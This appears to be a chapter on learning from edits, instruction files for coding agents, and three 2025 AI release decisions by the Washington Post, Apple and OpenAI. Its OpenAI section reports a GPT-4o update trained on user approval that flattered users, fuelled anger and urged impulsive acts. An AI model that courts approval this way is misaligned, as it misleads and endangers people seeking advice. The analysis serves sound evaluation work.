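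The tests with people were small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 73% of pairs. If that means 11 of the 15, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 89%. In another test, three people edited summaries to fit a preference they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with that preference in the prompt.

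### The assumption that does the work

PRELUDE assumes that the user has a hidden preference in each context, which drives all of their edits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can change and that people may make edits that contradict their own preferences. In the experiments, though, the preferences never changed, and all of them concerned style or presentation. The simulated user was not instructed to correct facts, and the researchers did not add mistaken edits to test their effect.

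The assumption is also built into the prompt used to interpret edits, which requests the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". If the shop's reviewer changes a 30-day refund deadline to 14 days and rewrites the surrounding explanation, the model has to describe the edit as a style preference. It might produce "prefers precise dates", and the next draft would follow that preference but still give the wrong deadline.

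The three people in the editing test were told to leave a summary alone if it met the preference, but they still edited 23% of the summaries written with the true preference in the prompt. Some of those summaries may not have followed the preference. If edits to the others exceeded the tolerance, CIPHER would look for a new preference even though it already had the right one.

### How one mistaken edit spreads

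Suppose a user likes short bullet points for history articles. One summary leaves out an important battle by chance, and she adds three sentences about it. The edit far exceeds the tolerance, so the model infers that she wants "detailed explanations", and CIPHER stores this preference with the article.

If CIPHER retrieves only one preference when she next asks for a summary of a history article, and the mistaken one is nearest, the whole summary will follow it. If it retrieves five, the other four probably mention bullet points and outweigh the mistaken one. Gao and colleagues report that, for this reason, one wrongly retrieved example usually does no harm.

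However, a mistaken preference can spread. Suppose it gets into a prompt, and the user is in a hurry and changes only a word or two of the long summary. The edit is smaller than the tolerance, so CIPHER stores "detailed explanations" again, this time with the new article. If this happens twice, three of the five nearest articles may have the wrong preference, and it will win the vote even though it comes from a single edit. Useful preferences spread in the same way, which probably helps CIPHER when the user reads every draft carefully.

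The vote is therefore a safeguard only if the stored preferences come from separate edits. If each of five preferences has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, there is about a 6% chance that three or more are wrong. If all five are copies of one inference, that chance is 20%. CIPHER never deletes stored preferences by itself, but users can read and change them because they are in plain words.

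### One edit as a target, a comparison and a cost

Systems can also learn from edits through fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's internal numbers using new examples. A mistaken edit has less influence in fine-tuning because it is one example among thousands, but nobody can find its effect and delete it afterwards. Gao and colleagues argue that users should be able to withdraw their consent to a system learning from their edits. With CIPHER, that means deleting some phrases, while a fine-tuned model has to be trained again without that user's edits.

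Misra and colleagues show that one edit can serve as three different training signals. Let *x* be the input, *y* the draft and *y*′ the final text. The model in training writes *y* for input *x* with probability π(*y* | *x*), and the original model does so with probability π₀(*y* | *x*).

**Target text.** The model learns to write what the user wrote. Training maximises the average of

log π(*y*′ | *x*)

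**Preference pair.** The model learns that the final text is better than the draft. Training maximises the average of

log σ(β log[π(*y*′ | *x*) / π₀(*y*′ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from the original. The formula rewards the model for making the final text more likely, relative to the draft, than it was under the original model. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

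**Cost.** The amount of editing, *c* = Δ(*y*, *y*′), measures how bad the draft was. A second model *f* learns to predict this cost by minimising the sum of (*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)². The drafting model then learns to write drafts that minimise the average of

*f*(*x*, *y*) + β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The theory uses a cautious version of *f*, which assumes the highest cost consistent with the data.

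The best training signal depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose a draft has five faults and the user fixes two. Training on the edited text as a target teaches the model to reproduce the other three, while using it in a preference pair teaches only that the edited version is better than the draft, which is true. In the theory, training on target texts can leave a gap of roughly (1 − γ) × *D* that more data won't close, where γ is the smallest chance that a single edit produces the best possible text and *D* is the distance between the original model and an ideal one.

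Preference pairs avoid this gap, but the data must cover the range of texts the trained model might produce. Learning from cost works best when a simple function can predict the cost and the original model already writes good drafts fairly often.

The analysis of target texts and preference pairs allows for some mistaken edits. It assumes that if an ideal model is four times as likely to write one version as another, users are four times as likely to change the worse version into the better one as to do the reverse. Under this assumption, occasional changes for the worse do little damage over thousands of edits.

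The larger problem is that the "ideal" drafts here are those that users edit least, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model, and these need not be correct. An error that nobody notices adds no edits, and even professionals miss serious ones, as the Dutch translators did. Correcting a wrong dose may change one token, while turning a paragraph into a list can change a hundred. A model that learned only from the amount of editing would therefore have much more to gain from better formatting than from correct doses.

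The effect of unedited drafts also depends on how they are used in training. A model trained on them as target texts learns to repeat any errors the reviewer missed. It learns nothing from them as preference pairs, because the two texts in each pair are identical and the formula gives the same value whatever the model does.

### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on the summary and email tasks from the CIPHER study. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, edited them. The simulated user was thorough in one dataset, applying every preference on its list, and partial in the other, applying only some of them each time. The researchers then had a thorough user edit 200 new drafts from each trained model. They measured the amount of editing per word of draft, so a score of 1 means about as many changes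 as the draft has words.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pair | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both signals at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

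Training on target texts nearly halved the editing of summaries when the data came from a thorough editor, but barely reduced it when the data came from a partial one. The theory predicts this difference. Preference pairs did better with partial editors, but in one case they left the model worse than before training. Models trained on preference pairs, alone or together with target texts, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring. They did not test learning from cost.

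Berger and colleagues used edits people made while correcting machine translations from English into German and Russian. Training on the edited texts first and on preference pairs afterwards gave the best results. The order matters because a preference pair changes only the relative probability of two texts, so a model that was unlikely to write either will probably still write neither. Their model often failed to translate into Russian before training. Preference pairs alone raised its score on one automatic measure from 65 to 73, while edited texts alone raised it to 94. Adding preference pairs after the edited texts raised it by about one more point. The study relied on automatic measures, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the difference.

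These results support learning from edits when the aim is to match a style or produce translations like those of careful editors, but they don't show that a model can learn which of its facts were wrong.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers often have a simpler way to make a correction last. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, before each task. When an agent makes a mistake, the user can add a line telling it not to do that again. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file.

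In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories with developer-written files, which averaged 641 words. Four agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with one generated by a language model. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by 2% (*p* = 0.37). The developers' files raised costs by up to 19%, and the generated ones by up to 23%.

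The agents did follow the instructions. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and less than once per hundred tasks when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps to explain the higher cost. A rule can therefore change what an agent does without making it more likely to solve the task. But the share of tasks solved doesn't measure every benefit of a file. If a team wants all its code to follow a certain convention, a file that makes the agent follow it is useful whether or not more tasks pass.

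Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on 17 tasks from three repositories. With Claude Code, 53% of runs succeeded without a context file and 56% with one. With Codex, success fell from 59% to 57%. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, since it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. Khatri also read the runs that nearly succeeded. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri concludes that such failures come from a lack of programming skill, which a list of facts about the repository doesn't supply.

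One line did seem to help, a note in one repository's file that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about a quarter sooner. The comparison covers only a few tasks, and Khatri did not plan it in advance. But the agent would otherwise have to discover this lasting fact on every task, so the line is a good candidate for a permanent rule.

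Neither study looked separately at the lines that came from corrections. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that a file's length had no significant effect on success, which suggests that adding a few lines to an ordinary file does little harm beyond the extra cost. The evidence is less reassuring for prompts with many rules that all apply to the same text.

### What happens as rules accumulate

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 given words. According to the summary in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. Some models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. With 150 to 200 instructions,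 models missed later ones noticeably more often than earlier ones, so a model could overlook the newest correction if it is added at the end of a long list.

Newer models do much better on this test. The software company Arize repeated it in 2026, and in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* it reports a roughly tenfold improvement in a year. But including a given word is one of the easier instructions to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed such an instruction 98% of the time when it was the only one. It kept lines of code within a maximum length only 87% of the time, and variable names within a length limit 79% of the time.

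Recent models still have trouble when the rules are more varied. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gave three models up to 20 instructions at once. Each model followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of the decline came from instructions that interfered with each other, especially one that required the answer in JSON, a rigid data format.

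*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as forbidden words and paragraph counts. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a response that obeyed all of them. Models can fail this test even if they rarely break any single rule. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, will follow all of them in fewer than 2% of responses. Still, an organisation that needs every draft to obey every rule can't achieve that by adding more rules.

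### The price of a rule for a one-off error

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 82.7% of instructions when given five and 62.1% when given 16, an average drop of about 1.9 percentage points for each instruction added. This gives a rough estimate of how much compliance falls when a one-off error is turned into a rule.

Suppose the online shop's prompt has ten rules that apply to every reply, and after the invented phone number the shop adds an eleventh rule against inventing phone numbers. If this lowers compliance with each of the other ten by 1.9 percentage points, it will add an average of 0.19 broken rules per draft, or nearly 1,000 a year over 5,200 drafts. The new rule could prevent at most about 18 invented phone numbers a year, if reviewers would have noted nine and missed another nine.

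The automatic check finds invented numbers without adding anything to the prompt. If there were no such alternative, the new rule might be worthwhile despite the extra broken rules, because a wrong phone number is worse than most of them. The shop's loss may also be much smaller than 1.9 points, because its rules could be easier than those in the study or its model better. Even at a tenth of that loss, the new rule would cause nearly 100 broken rules a year.

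Such a rule is also hard to remove, because it will appear to work. If one in 150 replies with phone numbers contains an invented number, there is a 51% chance that the next 100 such replies will contain none, even if the rule has no effect. After a few months without an error, nobody will want to delete the rule. Adding it is also tampering, and it takes up room in every later prompt.

Rules based on the shop's notes about names and tone would have failed for a different reason. The wrong names came from the altered form, and most of the objections to tone came from Ana.

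### Deciding when to adopt, narrow or remove a rule

CIPHER's vote among five preferences suggests that waiting for several independent corrections before adopting a rule could guard against one-off errors. An error that occurs in one draft in 1,000 has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 600 drafts, but only about a 2% chance of appearing three times or more. An error that occurs in 2% of drafts will almost certainly appear at least three times. With a threshold of three, a log with 40 kinds of error of the rarer kind would still produce about one false alarm.

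The corrections should also come from different drafts and from at least two reviewers. Otherwise Ana's 21 notes about formal language would pass. A team shouldn't wait for a third case before responding to a dangerous error, but the first response can be an automatic check or a replay.

A narrower rule does less harm to the rest of the output. CIPHER narrows each preference by storing it with its context, and the summaries in its test show how much harm a general preference can do. *LIFT* (2026) examined rules that apply only to certain sections of a document. With the number of rules per section held constant, rules elsewhere in the document only mildly affected the strongest models, but smaller models kept getting worse. The shop could therefore include its rule about sale goods only in prompts for refund requests, or at least put it under a heading for those requests.

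An agent can also look up instructions when it needs them. In one of Khatri's conditions, the agents had no standing instructions, only a hint that they could consult a set of reference pages. In the repository with slow tests, those pages contained the same text as the instruction file. Claude ran the full set of tests 1.7 times there, even less often than the 2.4 times when the file was always in its prompt.

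Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only what an agent needs and can't find in the repository's existing documentation, and to test a file before adopting it. They also removed whole categories of instruction from the generated files, and the results did not change. Teams could probably delete many lines without loss, but they need a way to find out which ones.

The last row of the table on fine-tuning suggests a method. Misra and colleagues kept several trained models available and let a program choose one for each new draft. The program picks the model with the lowest value of

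average edit cost so far − α√(log *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the number of drafts so far, *N* is the number that this model has written, and α is a setting. The subtracted term is large for a model that has written few drafts, so each gets a fair trial, and a model that leads to a lot of editing gradually drops out of use. In their experiments, this method never did very badly, although it was rarely the best.

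An organisation could apply the same method to two versions of a prompt, one with a rule and one without, and remove the rule if it brings no benefit. However, the amount of editing is the wrong measure for some rules. A rule that prevents wrong doses saves the reviewer only an occasional one-token edit, so a program that measures only the amount of editing might well discard it. For such a rule, the comparison should count wrong doses, using inputs that involve a dose and reviewers who check every dose against the source.

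## Three decisions to release, withdraw or restrict

If revised prompts and rules still leave too many errors, an organisation has to decide whether people should get the output at all. The Washington Post, Apple and OpenAI each made such a decision in 2025. The Post's own testers had warned it, news organisations had warned Apple, and a few of OpenAI's expert testers had warned OpenAI. In all three cases the output reached the public without anyone correcting it first, unlike the output that the shop's reviewers and the clinicians corrected.

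### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 the Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its mobile app. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* describes an episode as two artificial hosts discussing about four news stories, chosen to suit the listener's reading history. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized*, reports how Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, explained the process. She said that one language model turns an article into a short script, a second model checks the script for accuracy, and an artificial voice reads out the assembled result. She did not mention any check by a person.

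Post staff found serious mistakes within 48 hours. *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) cites four people who described invented quotes, misattributed quotes, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors frustrating, and another editor wanted the tool pulled immediately.

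The Post knew before the launch that many scripts had problems. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that testers judged whether scripts were publishable in three rounds, and that between 68% and 84% failed. According to the internal review, further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product review team still recommended a release, with plans to label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors and to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

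### What "fail when in doubt" does to a failure rate

The Post had told its testers to fail any script they were unsure about. This makes sense for a test meant to produce the fullest possible list of problems, since a doubtful script may contain a kind of error nobody has described yet. But it also makes the failure rate hard to interpret, because the rate includes scripts that a second look would have cleared.

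Unfounded doubt could explain the whole result only if testers had a great deal of it. Suppose only 10% of the scripts were unfit to publish. Even in the best round, when testers failed 68% of scripts, 58 of every 68 failed scripts would then have been acceptable, and testers would have doubted nearly two-thirds of the good scripts they read. How unsure a tester had to be to fail a script gives a rough lower limit on the share that were unfit. If testers failed a script only when they saw at least a one-in-five chance that it was unfit, and their estimates were right on average, then at least a fifth of the failed scripts, or 14% of all scripts in the best round, were unfit.

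The Post would have had a better answer if it had put unlabelled scripts by its own journalists into the queue as control drafts and applied the same rule to them. If testers had failed 30% of the control drafts, the formula for subtracting a translation agency's background edit rate would put the share of faulty machine scripts between 54% and 77%. If they had failed 50%, the range would be 36% to 68%.

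The meaning of the percentage also depends on what the testers read, which could have been the script for one story or for a whole episode. If they graded four-story episodes, and each story failed independently, 68% to 84% of episodes would fail if only 25% to 37% of stories did. If they graded single stories, a failure rate of 68% would leave about one four-story episode in a hundred free of faults.

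Tani gives the range for the three rounds but not their order or the number of scripts, so the figures don't show whether the product was getting better. If each round had 25 scripts, the best would have had 17 failures and the worst 21. The Wilson intervals would be 48% to 83% and 65% to 94%, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

A pass/fail grade also counts a clumsy script the same as one with an invented quote. To decide whether to release, the Post most needed the rate of invented quotes, which nobody has published. By the rule of thumb for clean replays, the Post would have needed about 300 scripts in a row without an invented quote to show that fewer than 1% contained one.

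### The product team's reasons

Before the launch, the Post's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, contrasted engineers with journalists on The Rebooting Show's *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*. For engineers, he said, "getting something slightly wrong is not the end of the world", whereas people in the media often treat it as if it were. He said he could see both sides. He also argued that a single 800-word article can't suit everyone curious about its subject, and that news companies lose their audience to other platforms when they don't offer the formats people want.

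Kattleman told Digiday that the podcast was meant to supplement the Post's existing podcasts and attract younger and more diverse listeners. She called it experimental. A spokesperson told Tani that a beta version is an ordinary stage in building a digital product, and that the Post fully launches a product only if it succeeds with customers. An executive at a rival news organisation thought the release was justified, since personalisation is one of the features users request most.

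These are good reasons to find out whether people want such a podcast, which a company can learn only by letting people use one. But they have little bearing on whether the scripts were accurate enough. The Post planned to judge the podcast by how often listeners returned and how much they engaged, so a listener who enjoyed an episode with an invented quote would count as a success on both measures. The team had also built an algorithm that scored episodes partly on factual accuracy, but neither Digiday nor Tani reports any scores.

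A note in the app told listeners to verify information against the original articles. That is fair warning, but few people who choose to listen to the news will then read four articles to check it. The newsroom staff's union objected in a statement to Chappell that the Post corrects errors in its articles but was holding the podcast to a lower standard.

The plan to work through the remaining problems after the launch is also hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion about small prompt changes. If the team meant to keep making such changes, its own evidence suggested they would not work. It may have planned larger ones, such as a different model or a different way of writing scripts, but it could have made those before the launch.

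The Post could have had a person check the scripts. Forbes launched an AI-voiced briefing in May 2026, and its head of product said her teams had learned from the Post's experience. According to Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing*, someone at Forbes checks each episode before it goes out. This is easier for Forbes because it makes one briefing a day for everybody. However, much of the personalisation in the Post's podcast is in the choice of stories. If listeners who pick the same hosts hear the same script for a given story, an editor could approve each script once and let the software combine the approved scripts.

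The evidence did not support a general release without such a check. If the lower limit of 14% applied to single stories, about 45% of four-story episodes would still contain at least one unfit script. A trial of checked scripts with a small group of volunteers would have shown whether people liked the format.

The Post kept the podcast. After the test results became public, a spokesperson gave TheWrap the same explanation about the beta stage (*Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*), and Digiday found the podcast still running in the app in mid-June 2026. The decision to keep it isn't evidence of its accuracy, since none of these reports includes a later failure rate.

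### Apple's summaries of the news

Apple's feature combined a phone's notifications from an app into a single short summary. In December 2024, one summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary joined three unrelated stories with semicolons. The technology site T3, which quotes it, identifies only the first story, about Mangione, as wrong.

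Other false summaries were also plausible claims in the style of a headline. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more that appeared with the BBC's logo: that Luke Littler had won the final of the world darts championship, which had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu that was shortened to "Netanyahu arrested", which turned a legal step into an event that never happened.

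The BBC complained in December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics replied that this was not enough. Apple then switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of iOS 18.3. It kept them for other apps but displayed them in italics. Silicon Republic reports that users could also turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen.

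### Restricting one type of input

Blocking one type of input works best when a failure is largely confined to that type, because the block then removes most of the errors and the model can still handle other inputs. The shop's wrong deadlines, for example, were largely confined to requests about sale goods.

Apple's false summaries may have been just as common in messages and email as in news alerts. The complaints don't rule this out, because they came from news organisations, which had a reason to look for false headlines under their own names. If the same model had told someone that a friend had cancelled dinner when the friend had only suggested a later time, nobody would have complained publicly.

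The restriction can still be right if errors are equally common in every type of app, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose one summary in ten is of news, and a false news summary does 50 times as much harm as a false summary of a personal message. News then accounts for 10% of the errors but about 85% of the harm. The factor of 50 is invented, but a false report of a death or an arrest, shown beside a broadcaster's logo, does more damage than a wrong summary of a dinner plan. Someone who gets an odd summary of a friend's message will also usually open the message, while many people read a news alert without opening the story.

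Apple's restriction was easy to put in place for two reasons. Apple could use an app's category to decide which notifications not to summarize, so it did not need another model to guess whether a text was news. Users also still got the alerts as the publishers had written them, so nobody had to write replacements for the summaries. By contrast, a hospital that stops using a tool to draft medication lists has to find someone to write them.

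Apple's rule covered entertainment apps as well as news, and it removed accurate summaries along with false ones. Apple could perhaps have allowed summaries of single alerts and blocked only those that merged several, but it would first have needed to know whether merging caused the errors.

### Complaints without a denominator

News reports described the content of only a handful of false headlines, out of an unknown number of summaries. If iPhones showed 50 million news summaries in a month, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 5,000 false summaries, and a rate of one in 100 would mean 500,000. A few published complaints are compatible with either rate. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple may have had no central record of them to count, and publishers would have learned of an error only when a reader sent a screenshot.

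Apple could have measured the error rate without looking at anyone's phone. It could have run the model on a large set of old headlines, grouped as they might arrive during a day, and had people compare each summary with the originals. Repeating the test with invented messages and emails would have shown whether the model made more errors on news.

The campaign group Reporters Without Borders told the BBC that the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No test could show that the risk is zero. If people checked 3,000 summaries and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 50,000 false summaries a month in the example above. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body for AI, also told the BBC that, apart from human oversight, firms had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never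 make things up.

Apple called the suspension temporary and promised improvements in a later software update. Judging whether such an update had made the summaries more accurate would require error rates from before and after the suspension.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

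OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses and making highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether people like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

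Before the launch, the model had done well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Expert testers had also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' concerns against the good test results, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

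Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI similarly writes that the launch was the wrong call and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

### When the numbers don't cover the failure

A metric can detect only failures that someone has thought to measure. A tester who talks to a model for an hour may notice something that no one has named, and the first note about it is likely to be vague. Comments like "slightly off", or "too definite" in the margin of a clinical note, give little detail, but either may refer to a real fault.

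The A/B test had a more specific weakness because it measured approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win. Both the training and the test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the test also used direct comparisons and patterns of use. A model that flatters people should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good, so the result was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

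Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers remark that something feels off in 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would comment on 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones. A comment therefore raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 23% (8 in 35). A good A/B test result would lower that figure only if faulty models were less likely than sound ones to do well in the test. If a flattering model is just as likely to do well, the figure stays at 23%.

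### Why hindsight favours the testers

In this example, 27 of the 35 comments were false alarms. People are more likely to remember a tester's doubts after a failed launch than after an update that turned out fine. These three cases also come from news reports, which seldom cover a company that ignored a vague warning and had no trouble. For both reasons, the cases can't show how often such warnings are right.

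OpenAI doesn't report how many testers had misgivings or how often they had raised similar ones before. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which is too few to judge the testers' reliability. Even if the testers had raised no concerns about five sound updates, the Wilson interval for their false-alarm rate would extend to 43%.

Hindsight also makes the comments seem more specific than they were. Once readers know that the model flattered people, a remark about its tone reads like a report of flattery. The tester might only have disliked the new style, as Ana disliked the shop's formal replies.

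A 23% chance of a serious fault may still justify waiting. If a delay does the same harm whether or not the model is faulty, and always prevents the bad launch, it is worthwhile when a bad launch would do more than about 4.4 times as much harm as the delay. That condition is easy to meet for a chatbot that people ask for personal advice. But OpenAI had options between launching at once and holding the update back indefinitely. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and turned their unease into a question that a short test could answer.

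For instance, testers could write 50 messages in which someone describes a bad plan with enthusiasm. Raters would then read the old and new models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one. If the old model endorsed 10 of the plans and the new one 25, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 48. If the two models did equally well and the testers couldn't tell them apart in a blind comparison, something other than the model probably caused their unease. This takes days, and the test can be reused for the next update.

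### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks. It committed to treating behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and list known limitations when it announces an update.

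The new tests should catch the same failure if it returns. The commitment to act on qualitative evidence matters more for failures nobody has thought of, but it will be harder to keep because it will sometimes delay an update that was fine. A dated record of every tester's concern, including concerns about updates that caused no trouble, would show after a few years how much weight such concerns deserve. OpenAI's post, written a week after the event, describes what the company intended to do, so it isn't evidence that the changes worked.

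Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further explanations from OpenAI staff. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models there, wrote that the update had launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company had not been nuanced enough in using feedback from users. These accounts are compatible, since the training and the instructions could both have contributed. OpenAI did not need to determine the cause before restoring the old version, because that removed every change at once.

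### How the cases compare

| | Washington Post | Apple | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before the decision | 68% to 84% of test scripts, too high by an unknown amount | Unknown | Unknown, with no test for sycophancy |
| Serious examples | Invented quotes | False reports of a shooting and an arrest | Encouragement of anger and impulsive acts |
| Person checked each output | No | No | No |
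| Could block the failing inputs | Hardly, since most news stories contain quotes | Yes, by type of app | No, since flattery can occur in any conversation |
| What users had without it | Articles and ordinary podcasts | The original alerts | The previous version |
| Decision | Release with a warning | Suspend for news and entertainment | Release, then withdraw |

Nobody checked the output first, so every error reached someone. The shop's reviewers cut the rate of wrong refund deadlines from 27% in the drafts to about 7% in the replies. Without reviewers, the model's own error rate would have to fall to about 7% to achieve the same result. An error rate that an organisation accepts in drafts can therefore be far too high for a product that publishes model output directly.

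The right restriction also depends on where the failure occurs. Apple could turn off its feature for news alone. OpenAI couldn't have restricted flattery by topic, because a conversation about a recipe can turn into one about a divorce, so it withdrew the whole version. The Post could have blocked individual scripts, using a program that searches the source article for the exact words of every quotation and rejects the script if any are missing. Like the shop's check on phone numbers, this needs no change to the prompt. It would catch most invented quotes, but not a real quote credited to the wrong person or a source's view presented as the newspaper's.

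All three companies could easily reverse course, which is a fair argument for trying something before it is perfect, provided someone notices the errors quickly and is willing to act on them. OpenAI noticed within days and reversed course. Staff at the Post found invented quotes within two days, but the Post kept the podcast. Before the launch, the Post could have decided to have editors read 100 scripts a week and to withdraw the podcast if more than one contained an invented quote. The product team and the newsroom would then have had an agreed test.
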